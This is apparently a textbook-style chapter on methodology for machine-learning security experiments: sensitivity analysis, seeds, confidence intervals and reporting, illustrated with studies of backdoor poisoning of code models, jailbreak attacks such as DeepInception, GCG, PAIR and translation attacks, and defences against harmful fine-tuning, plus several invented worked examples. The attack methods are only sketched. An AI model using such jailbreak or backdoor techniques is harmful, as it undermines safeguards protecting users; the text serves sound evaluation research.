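The example below shows how a paper on a backdoor detector might state both budgets. It assumes that each run takes five hours on one graphics processor.

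| | Defence | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Settings searched | Number of directions, 1 to 50; share of data removed, 5% to 15% | Poisoning rate, 0.1% to 10%; length of trigger |
| Settings kept fixed | Model that supplies the representations | Output chosen by the attacker; the victim's epochs and batch size |
| Runs | 30 settings against 3 practice attacks (90 runs) | 40 trials for each of 3 trigger types (120 runs) |
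| Computing time | 450 hours | 600 hours |
| Goal of the search | Lowest worst-case ASR on the practice attacks | Highest ASR on the frozen defence |
| Limit on side effects | Clean score falls by at most one point | Clean score falls by at most one point |
| Last trial that improved the best score | 19th of 30 | 38th, 12th and 15th of 40 |

The last row shows whether the search had levelled off. For the first trigger type, the attack was still improving at the 38th of 40 trials, so the experimenter should extend that search or report the ASR with a note that more trials would probably raise it.

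## Testing whether the conclusion survives other settings

A sensitivity analysis repeats an experiment under other reasonable settings to see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of inputs and attack B on 45%. If a longer input limit lowers these figures to 50% and 40%, A's lead shrinks, but A is still stronger. If the figures become 40% and 50%, the ranking reverses, and the claim that A is stronger needs to specify the input length.

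Let Δ(*s*) be A's ASR minus B's ASR at settings *s*. The claim that A is stronger holds only if Δ(*s*) stays above zero at all the settings it covers. A claim about the size of the lead, such as "15 points", holds only if Δ(*s*) stays roughly constant across those settings, which it rarely does.

A change in the order of two nearly equal methods means little. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, therefore counts a reversal as practical only if the two agents are more than half a percentage point apart both before and after the change. Lowering one scoring parameter from 0.25 to 0.10 reversed the order of five of 120 pairs on one of the benchmark's scores, but only two of those reversals met this threshold. For an ASR measured on a few hundred inputs, a threshold of several percentage points would be more sensible.

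Reversals in security experiments can be much larger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested two jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. Rewriting rephrases a request over several rounds, and DeepInception wraps it in a science-fiction story. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. After the limits on each attack changed, rewriting succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%.

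The original limits allowed the rewriting method up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. The new limits allowed each method five. Rewriting's original lead may therefore have come largely from its extra attempts, although the new limits also cut its separate searches from five to one, which gave it fewer starting points. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error, so the choice of requests is unlikely to explain them. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

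A reversal counts against a claim only if both settings are reasonable. In the same study, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong ranked first of eight attacks under a judge that checks for refusal phrases, with an attack success rate of 96.0%. It ranked last under a language-model judge, with 2.7%. In a review of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English. The phrase-matching judge had counted non-answers as successes, so its ranking is poor evidence about which attack works.

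### How the choice of grid can change the winner

Experimenters who tune their settings can still get contradictory results, because the search for the best settings has settings of its own. Cooper, Lu and colleagues showed this in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021) by comparing optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into updates. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of language model, on Wikipedia text with two optimizers that use momentum, Nesterov and Heavy Ball. For each optimizer, they searched for the best learning rate on two grids, with ten repeats of each combination.

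| Learning rates tried | Better optimizer |
|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | Nesterov |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Heavy Ball |

The finer grid contains all four values of the coarser one, plus five more. Apart from random variation, extra values cannot make an optimizer's best score worse, so Nesterov must have gained more from them than Heavy Ball did. This is probably because one of the new values suits Nesterov better than any of the original four. The finer grid is better evidence, but a grid with still more values could change the winner again.

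Their other example concerns Adam, a popular optimizer that divides each parameter's update by a measure of its recent gradients plus a constant, ε. Most people leave ε at a tiny default. With this default, Adam trained less accurate image classifiers than two simpler optimizers did, as an earlier study had found. When Cooper and colleagues also tuned ε and allowed very large values, Adam did about as well as the others. They had expected this, because a huge ε makes the divisor almost the same for every parameter, so Adam behaves like Heavy Ball. They note that a narrower claim, about Adam with a small ε, might have survived.

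### A search that can decline to conclude

To define the problem exactly, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who chooses the search settings and seeds and can erase any results it dislikes. The demon stands for habit and bad luck as well as for cheating. Let *p* be a claim such as "Nesterov beats Heavy Ball", and let ¬*p* be its denial. B*p* means that a reader of the results concludes *p*. The symbol ◇ₜ means that the demon can reliably bring something about with an average computing time of at most *t*. A procedure is safe from deception if

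¬(◇ₜB*p* ∧ ◇ₜB¬*p*)

Within the same time budget, the demon must not be able to lead readers to conclude *p* with one choice of settings and ¬*p* with another. The two grids of learning rates fail this condition.

Cooper and colleagues then modify random search, which tries settings drawn at random from a chosen distribution, so that it meets the condition:

1. Run *K* × *R* random trials.
2. Divide them into *R* groups of *K* trials.
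3. Draw a conclusion from each group in the usual way, for example by comparing the best run of each algorithm.
4. Accept a claim only if all *R* groups support it. Otherwise, conclude nothing.

The demon now has to get the same misleading result in every group at once. If each group has a 60% chance of supporting a claim, ten groups will all support it only 0.6% of the time, so the demon would need about 165 complete searches on average.

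The number of groups that guarantees safety is

*R* ≥ √(*t* × e^(γ*K*) / *K*)

with *t* counted in trials. The constant γ limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ: no outcome may be more than e^γ times as likely under one as under another. Because *R* grows only with the square root of *t*, an honest researcher can often defend against a demon with a much larger budget.

The guarantee requires many more trials when the permitted distributions differ a lot. Suppose the demon can run at most 10,000 trials and each group has ten. The researcher needs 386 groups (3,860 trials) with γ = 0.5, but 4,694 groups (46,940 trials) with γ = 1. The demon could not complete even one search of that larger size, so the guarantee holds but is of no practical use.

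Cooper and colleagues used a looser rule in their own test. They first ran a coarse search to find a good range for ε, then made 200 random runs with each optimizer. They drew 11 results at random, took the majority verdict, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 78.8% of the draws, the majority verdict was that plain gradient descent does not beat Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but one who requires 80% would draw none, so the threshold is another setting to fix in advance.

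Majority voting also makes a small lead look larger. If the 11 results are roughly independent, a verdict needs only about 62% of the individual results to win 78.8% of the majority votes.

The guarantee only rules out contradictory conclusions, so all the groups can still agree on the same mistake if, for example, the judge is faulty or truncation has removed the flaw from the input. The proof covers only random search with unanimous groups, within the permitted distributions and time budget, so it doesn't apply to the looser majority rule. It also doesn't cover a demon who directly controls the order of the training data. This matters in security because Qi and colleagues found that reshuffling the data could determine whether an attack on a safeguard succeeded.

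### Why statistical significance is no protection

A significance test asks whether chance could easily have produced the measured difference at the settings used. The measurement consists of two parts:

measured difference = Δ(*s*) + random error

More repeats shrink the random error but leave *s* unchanged. A thousand more runs on the coarse grid would make it more certain that Heavy Ball wins on that grid, but they wouldn't test the missing learning rates. Two contradictory results can therefore both be statistically significant and correct for their own settings.

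Repeating runs with new seeds may also miss the main source of uncertainty. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) examines benchmarks of methods that flag unusual data and finds that the choice of hyper-parameters and the number of datasets added substantially more uncertainty to the rankings than the seeds or evaluation metrics did. Most of the methods were classical ones with few settings, and the effect is likely to be larger in deep learning, according to the paper.

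Significance tests are still necessary, because an apparent reversal can itself be noise.

### Error from the test inputs

If an attack succeeds on a share *p* of *n* eligible inputs, the standard error of the ASR is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An ASR of 50% on 500 inputs has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 54%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many inputs.

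Comparing two attacks on the same inputs can reduce the error of the difference considerably. Suppose attack A succeeds on 250 of 500 inputs and attack B on 225, a gap of five points. If they had used two separate sets of inputs, the standard error of the gap would be 3.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. But if they used the same inputs, only those on which they disagree matter. Let *b* be the number on which only A succeeds and *c* the number on which only B does. The standard error is then

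√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With *b* = 45 and *c* = 20, the standard error is 1.6 points. The five-point gap is now about three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that A is better at these settings.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common sets of harmful requests mostly contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies used only 40 or 50. With 75 successes on 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

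Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison between two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original study claimed that reasoning models such as o1 were better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts on the public test sets from a chart.

| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | *p*-value |
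|---|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful requests, automated judge | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| 250 harmless requests | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

A *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The public data therefore support only the claim about harmful requests. When people judged the answers, the scores were 92% and 90%, with a *p*-value of 0.38, so the data no longer supported that claim either. Beyer and colleagues add that the original study's larger internal tests still support its overall claim. Their calculation treats the two models' answers as separate samples, although both models answered the same prompts. A paired test might detect a smaller difference, but it needs the results for each prompt.

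The experiments also varied small details of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request. On 100 prompts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five reasonable versions had attack success rates (ASRs) from 71% to 85%. The versions differed in the template around the prompt, the filter for forbidden tokens, or the model's numerical precision. Removing the system message, which contains the model's standing instructions, lowered the ASR to 47%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so chance may explain part of the spread among the five versions but is very unlikely to explain the drop to 47%.

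Beyer and colleagues also give reasons for using small test sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per prompt, and 50 prompts are enough to reveal a large effect. The standard error of a gap between two separate samples of 50 is at most ten points, so a gap of 40 points would stand out.

### Error from the seeds

Testing one trained model on more inputs gives a better estimate of that model's performance, but it doesn't show how another training run would have turned out. The spread between runs depends heavily on the task. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the accuracy of fine-tuned language models over five seeds had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one task and about 0.3 on another.

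Security can vary widely across training seeds even when clean accuracy is stable. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any successful attack within a given limit. For models that recognise handwritten digits, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.057 points for accuracy and 20.5 to 28.9 points for certified robustness.

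The ranking of methods can also depend on a single seed. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise, the safeguard against harmful fine-tuning discussed earlier, with another method, BECON. RepNoise had looked better in two of the tests, so the study repeated those tests with two more seeds. Lower scores mean less harmful answers after the attack.

| Attack | Safeguard | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
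|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise beats BECON only with the first seed. Three seeds are too few to settle which safeguard has the better average, particularly in the second test, where the averages are almost equal. The difference in stability is much clearer. BECON is the better choice in both tests against an attacker who keeps the most harmful of several runs, because its worst scores are 27.47 and 34.33, compared with 44.35 and 46.21 for RepNoise.

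Five victims attacked on the same 500 inputs do not amount to 2,500 independent inputs. If the ASR is near 50% and its standard deviation across seeds is four points, averaging five seeds reduces the error from seeds to 1.8 points. The error from the choice of inputs can still be as large as 2.2 points, so the total can reach 2.9. After a certain number of seeds, adding inputs reduces the total error more than adding seeds does.

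### A procedure

1. Write down the claim and the smallest gap that matters. For example: "Model V has a lower ASR than model W, and we treat gaps under three points as ties."

2. Choose the ranges before running the comparison. They should include the values recommended for each method and any others that a competent user might pick. For settings that the experimenter tunes, Cooper and colleagues recommend widening the range until performance starts to get worse, which shows that the best value isn't just outside it.

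3. Save the plan with a date. *TARE* (2026), a study of how backdoor defences rank, froze its protocol after three exploratory seeds and before eight confirmatory ones. One reversal was significant over all 11 seeds. Over the eight new seeds, the estimate pointed the same way but its interval reached zero. Readers can therefore tell that the significance depended partly on the exploratory runs.

4. Vary the settings jointly. Changing one at a time from a default misses reversals that need two changes at once.

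5. Repeat every combination with several seeds, using the same number for both methods.

6. Compare attacks on the same trained victims and the same inputs. To compare victims, use the same attack and inputs. In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, seeded random choices gave every poisoning attack the same target images.

7. Look for interactions. Calculate how much one setting changes the gap between the methods, and check whether that change depends on another setting.

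8. Report every combination, including those that contradict the claim.

When a real attacker can choose a setting, the experiment should instead search for the strongest attack, as described earlier. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps revising a request until another complies, with three sets of instructions. Against Mistral-7B, the best set succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. The second figure is closer to the real threat, but a fair comparison must also give a rival attack three sets of attempts.

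### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether model V is harder to attack than model W. They could train both models at every combination of three input limits (256, 512 and 1,024 tokens), three training lengths (2, 4 and 10 epochs) and five seeds, which takes 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90 training runs. Both 4 and 10 epochs are worth including because the attack success rate can rise and then fall as training continues, as it did in one of Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

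The experimenter runs the same attack on each victim, using 500 inputs that all 90 victims classify correctly. This keeps the denominator of the ASR fixed, although it favours easy inputs. The table shows invented averages over the five seeds.

| Input limit | Epochs | ASR of V | ASR of W | V's lead in points | Seeds with lower ASR for V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 38% | 45% | 7 | 5 of 5 |
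| 256 | 4 | 41% | 46% | 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 256 | 10 | 52% | 45% | −7 | 0 of 5 |
| 512 | 2 | 40% | 48% | 8 | 5 of 5 |
| 512 | 4 | 42% | 50% | 8 | 5 of 5 |
| 512 | 10 | 46% | 52% | 6 | 5 of 5 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 41% | 49% | 8 | 5 of 5 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 43% | 52% | 9 | 5 of 5 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 45% | 54% | 9 | 5 of 5 |

V has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than W in eight of the nine combinations of input length and training epochs, but W has the lower ASR at 256 tokens and ten epochs. The overall averages, 43% for V and 49% for W, don't show this reversal. A test that started from 512 tokens and four epochs and changed one setting at a time would also miss it, because it would cover only five of the combinations, and V has the lower ASR in all five.

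The flip comes from an interaction between input length and training time. Training for ten epochs instead of four reduces V's lead by 12 points at 256 tokens, by two points at 512, and not at all at 1,024. The table doesn't show why, but V may learn to rely on variable names when it reads little of each function and trains for long enough.

Before reporting the flip, the experimenter checks whether it could be noise.

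| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of V | 49% | 55% | 51% | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| ASR of W | 44% | 47% | 43% | 46% | 45% | 45% |

V's lowest figure is above W's highest. Variation across seeds gives the seven-point gap a standard error of 1.3 points. If variation across inputs adds 1.6 points, as in the earlier paired example, the combined standard error is about 2.1 points. Among nine combinations, chance will sometimes produce a gap of two standard errors, but a gap of more than three, as here, is unlikely. If the flip had been only two points, it would have been right to call that combination a tie or run more seeds.

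The results justify a conclusion like this: "With input limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, V's ASR was 6 to 9 points lower than W's at all three training lengths. With a limit of 256 tokens, V's ASR was lower after two and four epochs, but 7 points higher after ten." They do not justify the broader claim that V is more robust than W. Someone limited to 256 tokens can still choose V if they train it for two or four epochs and check that its clean accuracy is good enough.

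### Using checkpoints instead of separate runs

The experimenter could instead train each victim once for ten epochs and save checkpoints after epochs 2 and 4. This cuts the number of training runs from 90 to 30, but total training only falls from 480 epochs to 300. The number of attacks stays at 90.

As Hayes and colleagues' results suggested, a checkpoint can differ from a separate shorter run when the learning rate decays. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero. After four epochs of the ten-epoch run, it is still at 60% of its starting value, whereas a four-epoch run has reached zero. Adding up the rate over time gives the checkpoint the equivalent of 3.2 epochs at the starting rate and the four-epoch run only 2.0. The checkpoint has also missed the final period of small updates. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned for 40 epochs and cut the rate to a tenth after epoch 30, so a checkpoint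 from epoch 30 would have had no training at the lower rate.

If the learning rate is constant, a checkpoint saved after four epochs of a longer run should match a separate four-epoch run with the same seed, apart from small hardware effects. If the rate has to decay, the experimenter can use checkpoints to find combinations of settings where the ranking may flip, then retrain the victim models for those combinations. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed, so an unusual seed can affect three rows of the table at once.

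### A cheaper design

When 90 trainings are too many, the experimenter can start with the extreme settings. In the example, the four corners are 256 and 1,024 tokens, each with 2 and 10 epochs. Adding the middle combination of 512 tokens and 4 epochs makes five settings. Training both models with two seeds at each setting takes 20 trainings. This design would have found the flip, which lies at a corner. Three new seeds for both models at that corner add six trainings, bringing the total to 26. The experimenter should also report these new seeds separately, because the earlier result is the reason for running them.

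Tests at the corners, where each setting is at its lowest or highest value, can miss a reversal that occurs only at intermediate values. They also provide little evidence about settings outside the plan, such as the learning rate.

If a model costs too much to train more than once or twice, the experimenter can vary everything that doesn't require retraining, including the attack's settings, the judge and the test inputs. A smaller version of the model can show which training settings are likely to matter, although its ranking may not carry over to the full-size model. If there is money for only one more training run of each model, that run should use the reasonable setting most likely to favour the model that has done worse so far. In the example, V's developers had recommended neither 512 tokens nor four epochs, so someone who had tested only those settings might pick ten epochs and a shorter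 limit.

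## Reporting the settings and judging a published result

Papers on attacks against models of code often include a passage on "threats to internal validity". In three papers on backdoors, little of this passage addresses whether another batch size or length limit would have changed the result, though readers might expect it to.

### What validity statements cover

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* introduced AFRAIDOOR in 2023, an attack that renames the variables in each poisoned function, using different names for each function. In the paper's validity statement, the team reports that it used the code released with CodeT5, took the pre-trained models from a well-known public library and obtained summarization results similar to the published ones. The team concludes that the threats to internal validity are "minimum".

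Le and colleagues found that the settings of the spectral-signature defence could change the attack success rate (ASR) by almost 96 points, but they name only programming errors as a threat to internal validity. To reduce that threat, they used the official code for CodeBERT and CodeT5, and two of them independently checked the code for the defence. They call the remaining threat minimal.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, studied natural backdoors. These are patterns that a model trained on clean data associates with a particular answer, so an attacker can use them as triggers without poisoning anything. They report two threats to the validity of their results. They looked for triggers only in code, not in comments or search queries, and they tested defences only on triggers found by a single tool. Using one tool could favour the most successful defence,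 which trains the model to ignore triggers found by that same tool.

These statements all omit the length limit, the number of epochs and the batch size, although the ALERT study had named length and epochs as threats to validity. Chen and colleagues tested all three in another part of their paper, where they retrained CodeBERT to detect defects and changed one of seven settings at a time: batch size, truncation length, epochs, learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The ASR stayed around 40%.

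This is useful evidence of stability, but it covers one model and one task, and it would miss an effect that appears only when two changes are made together. Chen and colleagues also reused triggers found on the original model, so the steady ASR shows only that those triggers still worked after retraining. A new search against each retrained model might have found stronger triggers for some models than for others.

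### Why a matching clean score is not enough

Official code and a clean score close to the published one make it unlikely that a bug ruined the training or that the victim model learned too little, as PLBART did in one of the batch-size experiments. But the clean score and the ASR measure behaviour on different inputs. In an adversarial-example experiment, clean accuracy determines how many correct answers the attack could turn wrong, but not how many it does, so the same clean accuracy is compatible with any ASR from 0% to 100%. A clean score is even less informative about a backdoor, because ordinary test data rarely contain the trigger and attackers design backdoors to leave answers to ordinary inputs unchanged.

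The three papers' own results show how far the scores can separate. Each row compares two versions of CodeBERT.

| Study | What differed | Clean scores | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Settings of the defence | BLEU 0.15 and 0.18 below the original model | 28% and 98% |
| Chen and colleagues | Type of defence | Accuracy of 62.6% and 63.7% | 1.9% and 47.1% |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* | Type of trigger, after a defence | BLEU of 16.9 and 17.4 | 8% and 96% |

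Matching a published result also shows only that it holds under the settings used. A sensitivity analysis is needed to find out whether it is stable under others. Reusing official code can even hide instability. The official RepNoise tests gave the same scores on every rerun, and the failures appeared only when Qi and colleagues shuffled the data.

The AFRAIDOOR team had limited computing resources, so they used smaller batches than the published settings (24 for CodeBERT and PLBART, 32 for CodeT5), and BLEU was 0.78 lower on average. This probably did little harm to their main comparison between triggers, because each model had the same batch size for every trigger. The team also poisoned 5% of 300,000 training examples, which was enough for an ASR of about 94% or more whenever no defence was used.

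The defence's settings were a bigger threat. Le and colleagues tested the same three types of trigger, also on CodeBERT at a 5% poisoning rate, and got the opposite ranking with the usual defence settings.

| Trigger | ASR after defence, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* | ASR after defence, Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (AFRAIDOOR) | 96% | 0% |
| Fixed | 8% | 98% |
| Grammar | 10% | 100% |

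Different definitions of attack success rate (ASR) could explain the results for fixed and grammar triggers. The AFRAIDOOR team also ran the detector on the test inputs and counted every triggered input that it caught as a failed attack. Le and colleagues' formula leaves those inputs out of the calculation. If the detector catches 92 of 100 triggered inputs and the backdoor works on the other eight, the same poisoned model has an ASR of 8% by the AFRAIDOOR team's definition and 100% by Le and colleagues'.

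The definitions cannot explain the adaptive result, because on the same model and inputs the AFRAIDOOR team's score can never be higher than Le and colleagues', and here it is 96 points higher. The detector must have performed very differently in the two studies. For summarization, the AFRAIDOOR team reports that the detector found between 2% and 15% of the adaptive poisoned examples when it removed 1.5 times as many examples as the team had poisoned. Le and colleagues' figures imply that the detector found about 94% in their best setting, which removed twice as much data. The studies also differed in other ways, and it is unclear which difference mattered most.

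A more useful validity statement for AFRAIDOOR might have read: "We used smaller batches than the published settings, which lowered BLEU by 0.78 on average. Each model had the same batch size for every trigger, so the smaller batches are unlikely to explain the ranking of the triggers. The ranking may depend on the detector's settings and on how we count the inputs it catches."

### How often authors support or discuss a threat

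*Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, by Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, reviewed 95 papers from a neighbouring field that studies how well people understand code. The papers, all published before 2020, mentioned threats to validity 409 times. They described a way to reduce the threat in 198 of these mentions (48%), but cited evidence that the threat was real in only 31 (8%). Those 31 mentions came from 20 papers.

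The evidence was often poor. For the three most common threats, 17 of the 18 cited studies failed the reviewers' criteria, which included reporting an analysis of the threat. Muñoz Barón and colleagues then searched for better evidence. They found six studies with evidence that a program's length affects how well people understand it, and seven with evidence against. All six supporting studies included students, while every study that tested only experts found no effect.

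The 8% figure doesn't apply to machine-learning security, because the experiments involve different threats and no human readers. The finding about program length doesn't apply either, since people don't stop reading at a fixed token. But in both fields, a threat can probably matter in one experiment and not in another, so readers learn little when a paper names a threat without evidence from a similar setting. That evidence is often easier to get in machine learning, because a researcher can retrain a small model with a different length limit, whereas repeating a study of human readers requires recruiting new participants.

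In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 security papers from the previous decade for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three, and the papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls they contained. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples, not at random, so these figures are not precise estimates for the whole field.

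Two of the pitfalls concern settings and comparisons. Biased parameter selection means that the final settings depend on the test set, for example because someone adjusted a detection threshold on it. A separate validation set usually solves this. An inappropriate baseline means that a paper compares its method with too few alternatives, or only with near copies of itself. For example, Arp and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier did better than VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities, on the same data.

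Neither definition directly covers the case where a researcher tunes one model carefully and leaves the model it is compared with at its default settings. The reviewers also had trouble detecting biased selection, because some papers did not report their hyper-parameters or how they were tuned.

Evertz and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier review, looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the instances. This figure doesn't show that discussion has declined since the earlier review, because the two reviews used different lists of pitfalls. The newer list leaves out parameter selection and baselines, so the newer review has no updated count for either.

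The most common omission was the exact version of the model, which 53 papers left out entirely and another nine left out in part. None of these 62 papers discussed the omission, whereas ten of the 24 papers affected by truncation discussed the truncation. The version can change the result greatly. In the secret-key test described earlier, the ASR was 4.6% against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% against another. Naming the compression level isn't enough, since two distributions of CodeLlama, both compressed to 4 bits, had ASRs of 15% and 58%.

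### A filled-in reporting table

The table below reports an invented experiment in which a renaming attack targets two vulnerability detectors, J and K. Both train on the same 20,000 functions.

| | Model J | Model K | Who chose it, and on which data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | Release 1.2, 16-bit | Release 3.0, 16-bit | Experimenters: newest releases on 1 March |
| Length limit | 512 code tokens | 512 code tokens | Experimenters: lengths in the training set |
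| Test inputs cut | 31% | 26% | Measured with each model's tokenizer |
| Epochs and stopping rule | Up to 10; kept epochs 4 to 6 | Up to 10; kept epochs 7 to 9 | Experimenters: best validation accuracy |
| Effective batch size | 32 | 32 | J's developers, for defect detection; experimenters copied it for K |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | Experimenters: best of five values for each model by validation accuracy |
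| Training seeds | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | Experimenters: before the first run |
| Attack budget | 30 names per variable; 2,000 queries per function | Same | Experimenters: pilot on 200 validation functions |
| Eligible test inputs | 1,310 of 2,000 | 1,340 of 2,000 | Functions the victim gets right before the attack; mean over seeds |
| ASR, with range over seeds | 48% (45% to 51%) | 41% (37% to 44%) | Test set, used once |

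Readers can use the last column to see where a comparison may be unfair. In this example, the batch size may favor J because J's developers chose it for their own model. Tuning the learning rate separately for K reduces the problem but may not remove it. An entry such as "from earlier work" would hide this, so the entry needs to identify who chose the value and for which task. If the experimenters had set the query limit by looking at test results, the column would also reveal biased parameter selection.

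A poisoning study should add rows for the number of poisoned examples and the share of triggers past the input length limit. A jailbreak study should add rows for the judge, the number of tries per request and the maximum answer length.

### A procedure for judging a claim

1. Write down the claim and the gap that supports it. List every setting that differs between the two sides, checking the appendix and the code as well as the main text. If the paper leaves out a setting, list it as unknown.

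2. Predict which way each difference pushes the result: towards the claim, against it, or in an unclear direction.

3. Estimate how large each push could be. The best source is a breakdown in the paper itself, such as the ASR for short and long inputs. The next best is a study that varied the same setting on a similar task. Compare the pushes towards the claim with the reported gap. Adding them together gives only a rough total, because settings can interact.

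4. Accept the claim if the differences push against it or are clearly too small to explain the gap. Narrow it if only part of the evidence avoids the problem. Reject it if the differences could explain the whole gap. Rejecting a claim means that the paper doesn't support it, not that it is false.

### The procedure applied to an invented abstract

> We present Quill, a renaming attack on vulnerability detectors, and Fortis, a detector that resists it. Quill succeeds on 52% of functions against a standard detector, compared with 41% for an older attack, but on only 34% against Fortis. Fortis also resists backdoors. When an attacker poisons 0.1% of the training data, the backdoor succeeds 6% of the time against Fortis and 78% of the time against the standard detector.

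The body of this imaginary paper gives the following settings. The test set has 2,000 functions, and each detector has three training seeds.

| | Standard detector | Fortis |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 512 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Batch size | 4 | 32 |
| Epochs | 5 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Clean accuracy | 64% | 68% |

**The claim that Quill is stronger than the older attack holds for this detector and these query limits.** Both attacks targeted the same trained detectors and chose from the same names. The only unequal setting was the query limit, which was 500 per function for Quill and 2,000 for the older attack. Extra queries can't hurt an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds, so this difference, if anything, favored the older attack. Quill's 11-point lead is also more than five times the error from the choice of test functions.

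The claim that Fortis resists Quill should be narrower. The 18-point gap mixes the effect of the detector's design with that of its shorter input limit, which may keep some of Quill's changes from reaching the model. The paper helps separate the two by reporting the attack success rate by length. Functions of up to 256 tokens, which both detectors read whole, make up 60% of the eligible inputs. Quill succeeds on 51% of these against the standard detector and 40% against Fortis. On longer functions, the figures are 53.5% and 25%, so much of the gap comes from inputs that Fortis reads only in part.

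The remaining 11-point gap is about three standard errors, counting variation across both seeds and test inputs. Fortis's higher clean accuracy probably biases the comparison slightly against Fortis, since the extra functions it gets right may be easy to flip. The batch sizes still differ, and it's unclear how that affects renaming attacks. The results support the claim that Fortis, as trained here, was harder to attack than the standard detector on functions of up to 256 tokens, but they don't show that its design is the reason.

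**The claim that Fortis resists backdoors should be rejected.** The gap between Fortis and the standard detector is 72 points, but two differences in their settings favor the claim. With the same number of epochs and the same learning rate, the standard detector made eight times as many updates as Fortis. In Wang and colleagues' summarization experiments, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 cut the mean ASR by more than 75 points. Here the batch size increases from 4 instead of 1 and the task is different, but a similar effect could account for the whole gap. Fortis's shorter input limit may also have removed some triggers.

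Fortis's good clean accuracy is not enough to support the claim. The researchers would need to retrain both detectors with the same batch size and a learning rate tuned for each, and count the triggers each one receives.
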